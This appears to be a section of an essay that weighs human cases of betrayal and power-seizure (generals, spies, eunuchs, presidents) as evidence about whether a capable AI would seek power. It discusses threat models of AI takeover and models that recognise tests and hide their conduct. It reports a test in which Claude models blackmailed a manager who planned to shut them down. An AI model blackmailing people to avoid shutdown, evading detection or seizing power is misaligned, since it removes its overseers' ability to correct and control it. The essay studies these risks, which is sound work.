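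**Successor models.** AI systems now help train other AI systems. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of misconduct in models, such as violating people's privacy. It read the literature, proposed methods and trained models, and it found fixes for all ten that improved scores on public tests without making the models less capable. The study tested whether Claude can improve a model when asked, not whether it would pass on aims of its own.

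A model might unintentionally pass on its traits to another model trained on its output. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists written by a misbehaving model passed on some of its misconduct, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The traits generally did not pass to a model built from a different original, so a developer could reduce this risk by having an unrelated model write the training data.

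## Features that decide whether a human case applies to AI

People and AI systems differ in many ways. For example, an AI model can sometimes pass on its traits to another model through a list of numbers, which a retiring general can't do with his ambitions. But a difference weakens a comparison between people and AI only if it bears on why the people behaved as they did.

### What makes an analogy strong

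The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that counting shared features is a poor way to judge an analogy, because some similarities are irrelevant and others count against the conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. A more recent argument is that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. But those microbes survive despite the cold, so the cold that Mars shares with Antarctica counts against life there. Life was more likely on Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was warmer and therefore less like Antarctica.

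The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required the shared features to be causes of the outcome in the known case. Paul Bartha proposed a looser test, which requires a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the known case, and no known difference that would break that connection in the new case.

Caesar marched on Rome with soldiers who depended on him for land, and he had reason to fear a trial if he gave up his command. An AI that ran a company's computers would also have leverage, but it might have nothing like his fear of a trial. In that case, we could learn little from his example about whether the AI would use its leverage.

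### Where the agent's aims come from

People start a job with interests from outside it, such as supporting their children, paying their debts and living comfortably. A model has no family and no life before training. If private interests like these caused most human betrayals, as debts seem to have caused many cases of spying, AI should be safer than people because it lacks them.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, while developers mostly try to reward models for good conduct and can watch them far more closely. But he also expects future models to spend much more of their training on long tasks scored by a program, which could give them other drives, such as a dislike of running out of time. We can be fairly confident that a model has no debts, but its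 training makes it much harder to rule out aims of its own.

Developers also have more influence over an AI's values than superiors have over a person's, which favours AI. A sultan could choose a boy's teachers, but a developer can choose nearly everything a model reads and start again if the result is bad. How much this helps depends on whether the chosen values hold in new situations, and the evidence on that is mixed. Davidson adds that if an AI had taken over, this would be evidence that its training had failed, so we should expect it to have worse values than the average AI. People who seize power are probably worse than the average person too.

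### When seeking power would pay

Carlsmith thinks people often skip several steps when they infer, from the fact that power helps with almost any goal, that a capable AI would try to seize it. The AI would have to make plans and carry them out, and some of the plans it considered would have to involve gaining power. It would have to care about results far enough ahead to have time to use the power. It would also have to prefer its best plan for seizing power to its best alternative.

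He illustrates that last condition with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She would have to lie and then live abroad under a false name. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money, minds what she would have to do, and fears getting caught.

Her choice resembles that of a president who might stay in office past his term. Suppose her present life is worth 2 to her, the money is worth 10, a failed theft is worth −10, and guilt would subtract 3 from the value of a successful one. She should then steal only if her chance of success is above about 71%. If guilt would subtract 9, she would stay honest even if she were certain to succeed.

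Fear of failure and moral scruples could both fail to restrain an AI much more capable than people. If it could take over the world easily, it would have little reason to fear failure. If it had many ways to take over, it could probably find one that its scruples did not rule out, as if the employee had found a way to steal that gave her a guilt of 3 instead of 9. Even a slight preference for having the power would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

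A large *ability gap* therefore makes betrayal more likely unless the AI's values rule it out. We can be fairly confident about the direction of this effect but not its size, because no human adviser has ever surpassed his king in ability by as much as a superintelligent AI might surpass us.

*Rivals* who can resist make betrayal less attractive. The human evidence for this, such as the contrast between Tang and Ming eunuchs, is about as good as any in the subject. Carlsmith points out that slightly weaker AIs would probably already exist when the first superintelligent AI appeared, and some of them could help to guard it. But people would depend on those guards, which might cooperate with the AI they were guarding or pursue goals of their own.

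*Detectability* also makes loyalty more likely, as the Danish tax audits showed for income that only the taxpayer reported. It is unclear whether AI will be easier or harder to catch than people. A developer can read a model's reasoning and run the same test a thousand times, which no employer can do with an accountant. But some models can already recognise tests, and a more capable one might hide its conduct better.

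### Secure and threatened power

Acton thought absolute power was the most corrupting kind. A 2026 argument is nearly the opposite: competing for power makes people worse, and completely secure power would make most of them better. No ruler in history has been completely secure. Kings feared for their families' lives, and advisers lied to them. A Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in later years.

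A ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI would have an honest adviser and no rivals. Making everyone rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing, so even slight goodwill, which most people have, would be enough. The argument's proponent puts the chance of a good outcome at 90% to 99%, but admits to great uncertainty and would prefer that nobody built such an AI yet.

Mancur Olson made an older argument for security in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who settles down and rules has a reason to keep order and let people prosper, because he can tax them again next year. Tyler Cowen objects in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that real dictators such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximising businessmen. Olson's argument also gives no reason to expect good treatment from a ruler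 whose machines do all the work, since such a ruler would not need productive subjects.

Some experiments suggest that insecurity makes leaders worse. In five experiments reported in *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010), leaders mostly served their group. But when their position was unstable, those who liked to dominate withheld useful information from the group and excluded a skilled member. They stopped when the group faced a rival. *On keeping your enemies close* found in three experiments that such leaders stayed close to members who threatened their power, but only when that power was unstable. In *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless*, people with power showed more physical signs of feeling threatened when they could lose it.

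But misconduct doesn't always stop when the threat is gone. In the experiments where leaders set their own pay, nobody could remove them, yet those with more power still made selfish choices more often. In *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, people in privileged positions spent more of their money exaggerating threats to their group. They may have been competing to keep their positions, or privilege itself may have made them less considerate.

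Leopold II is the critics' favourite example. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) calls his rule a nearly perfect natural experiment, because he needed broad support in Belgium but only a small group of supporters in the Congo, where he ruled far more cruelly. The paper also compares Leopold's rule with that of Mobutu Sese Seko, a later Congolese dictator, to see whether racism alone might explain the difference. A defender of secure power can reply that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with unlimited wealth would have no reason to force anyone to collect it.

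The critics answer that a ruler who doesn't need people may neglect or replace them. He might impose his religion on everyone, or choose an AI that flatters him over one that tells him the truth. A life without difficulties might make him complacent instead of wise. Given these objections, 90% seems far too high, although nobody has direct evidence because nobody has ever held such power.

Evidence on governments points to both threat and opportunity as causes of repression. Governments usually answer threats with force, and *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* calls this one of the most consistent findings in research on repression. Ratner's *Opportunity Seizure* reports on four political scientists who argue that states sometimes repress people just because they can. In *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, Ritter (2014)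 used data on all states from 1990 to 2004 and found that when leaders were more secure in their jobs, repression was less likely to happen but more severe when it did.

Security could also affect an AI in both ways. The Claude models that blackmailed a manager in a test had learned that he was about to shut them down, and an AI that nobody could shut down would not have that motive. It would also have no reason to fear failure. Which effect is larger depends on what the AI wants, so we can infer little about its conduct from the security of its power alone. The 2026 argument was about human rulers, and it applies to an AI only if the AI already has some goodwill.

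### Changes in the holder, and copies

Holding power may permanently change a person, but it can't change a model's weights as long as developers don't update them from its experience in use. We can then be confident that this difference favours AI, although a new situation could still bring out tendencies the model already has.

Many *copies* of one model could also act alike. If ten officers each had an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, the chance that all ten would join would be one in ten billion. For ten copies of a model in the same situation, each with a 10% chance of joining, it could be close to 10%. Real officers' choices are not independent, since each watches the others, but an army usually contains some people whose scruples hold back the rest, and an army of copies might contain none.

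This makes a very large failure more likely, even if it makes small ones no more common. Its one advantage is that testing one copy provides evidence about all of them. Carlsmith notes that copies need not cooperate, since each might want power for itself, like clones of a selfish person. He also thinks AIs from companies with different training methods are less likely to go wrong together.

### The human cases side by side

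The table compares the main cases on the five features that vary most among them. The entries are rough judgements. For experts, the "superior" is the customer.

| Case | Superior shaped the agent's values | Rivals could resist | Betrayal easy to detect | Agent knew much more | Power was secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders setting their own pay | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mayors in their last term | No | Some | Sometimes | Often | Until the term ended |
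| Dentists and mechanics | No | Few | No | Yes | Mostly |
| American spies | Little | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Roman governors | No | Few | Yes | About the province | Until the term ended |
| East India captains | No | Few | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| American agencies | Little | Yes | Usually | Yes | Mostly |
| Mamluks in Cairo | Yes | Yes | Yes | About war | No |
| Tang eunuchs | Partly | Few | Yes | About the palace | For a time |
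| Children of frail parents | Yes | Few | No | Often | Mostly |
| Modern officers | Partly | Yes | Yes | About war | No |
| Presidents at a term limit | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Rising states | No superior | Yes | Usually | No superior | No |
| A very capable future AI | Largely | Depends on other AIs | Uncertain | Probably | Uncertain |

The children of frail parents may be the closest match to a very capable AI, and most of them treat their parents fairly well. But counting similarities doesn't work, as this case shows. Affection probably explains much of the children's loyalty, and the table has no column for it. If an AI has nothing with the same effect, the comparison fails Bartha's second test, however many columns match.

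The human cases hardly vary on the three features missing from the table. All the people involved had private interests, could change while they held power, and had no copies. We therefore can't learn from history how much difference those features make.

### How much weight an analogy can carry

Suppose that a third of comparable humans defect, which is roughly the share of presidents who tried to outstay their last term. Suppose also that someone who ignored the human cases would put the chance of an AI defecting at 10%. If there is a 20% chance that the human rate transfers to AI, and otherwise the 10% stands, the blended estimate is

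0.2 × 33% + 0.8 × 10% ≈ 15%.

If the chance of transfer is 60%, the estimate rises to 24%. This analogy can't raise it above 33%, even if transfer is certain. When the chance of transfer is low, the estimate depends mostly on the other evidence. For example, with a 20% chance of transfer, someone who starts at 50% instead of 10% would end up at about 47%.

An analogy can also be reassuring. If only 1% of comparable humans defected, a 60% chance of transfer would lower the estimate from 10% to about 5%. The choice of comparable humans can therefore affect the estimate more than the arithmetic does.

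Several human cases that share a motive are little better than one as evidence about AI. Suppose someone gives a conclusion about AI a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks that each of five historical cases doubles the odds. If the cases are independent, the odds become 32 to 9, a probability of 78%. But suppose all five agents betrayed their superiors to enrich their families. If an AI has no motive of that kind, none of the five cases applies to it. The cases after the first therefore mainly make us surer about people, and the probability for AI should be closer to 18%, which is what a single doubling gives.

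Famous cases also mislead because some kinds of conduct are written about more often than others. Imagine 1,000 generals, of whom 20 rebel. If historians write about every rebel but only one in fifty of the loyal generals, a reader will find about 20 of each and might conclude that half of all generals rebel, when only 2% do. The bias can also make good conduct look more common than it is, since Romans loved to retell the story of Cincinnatus going back to his farm, and nobody writes about a spy who was never caught.

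Writers on AI policy often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and this comparison has the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews their work and cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that there is only one such case to learn from and that its historical record may be biased.
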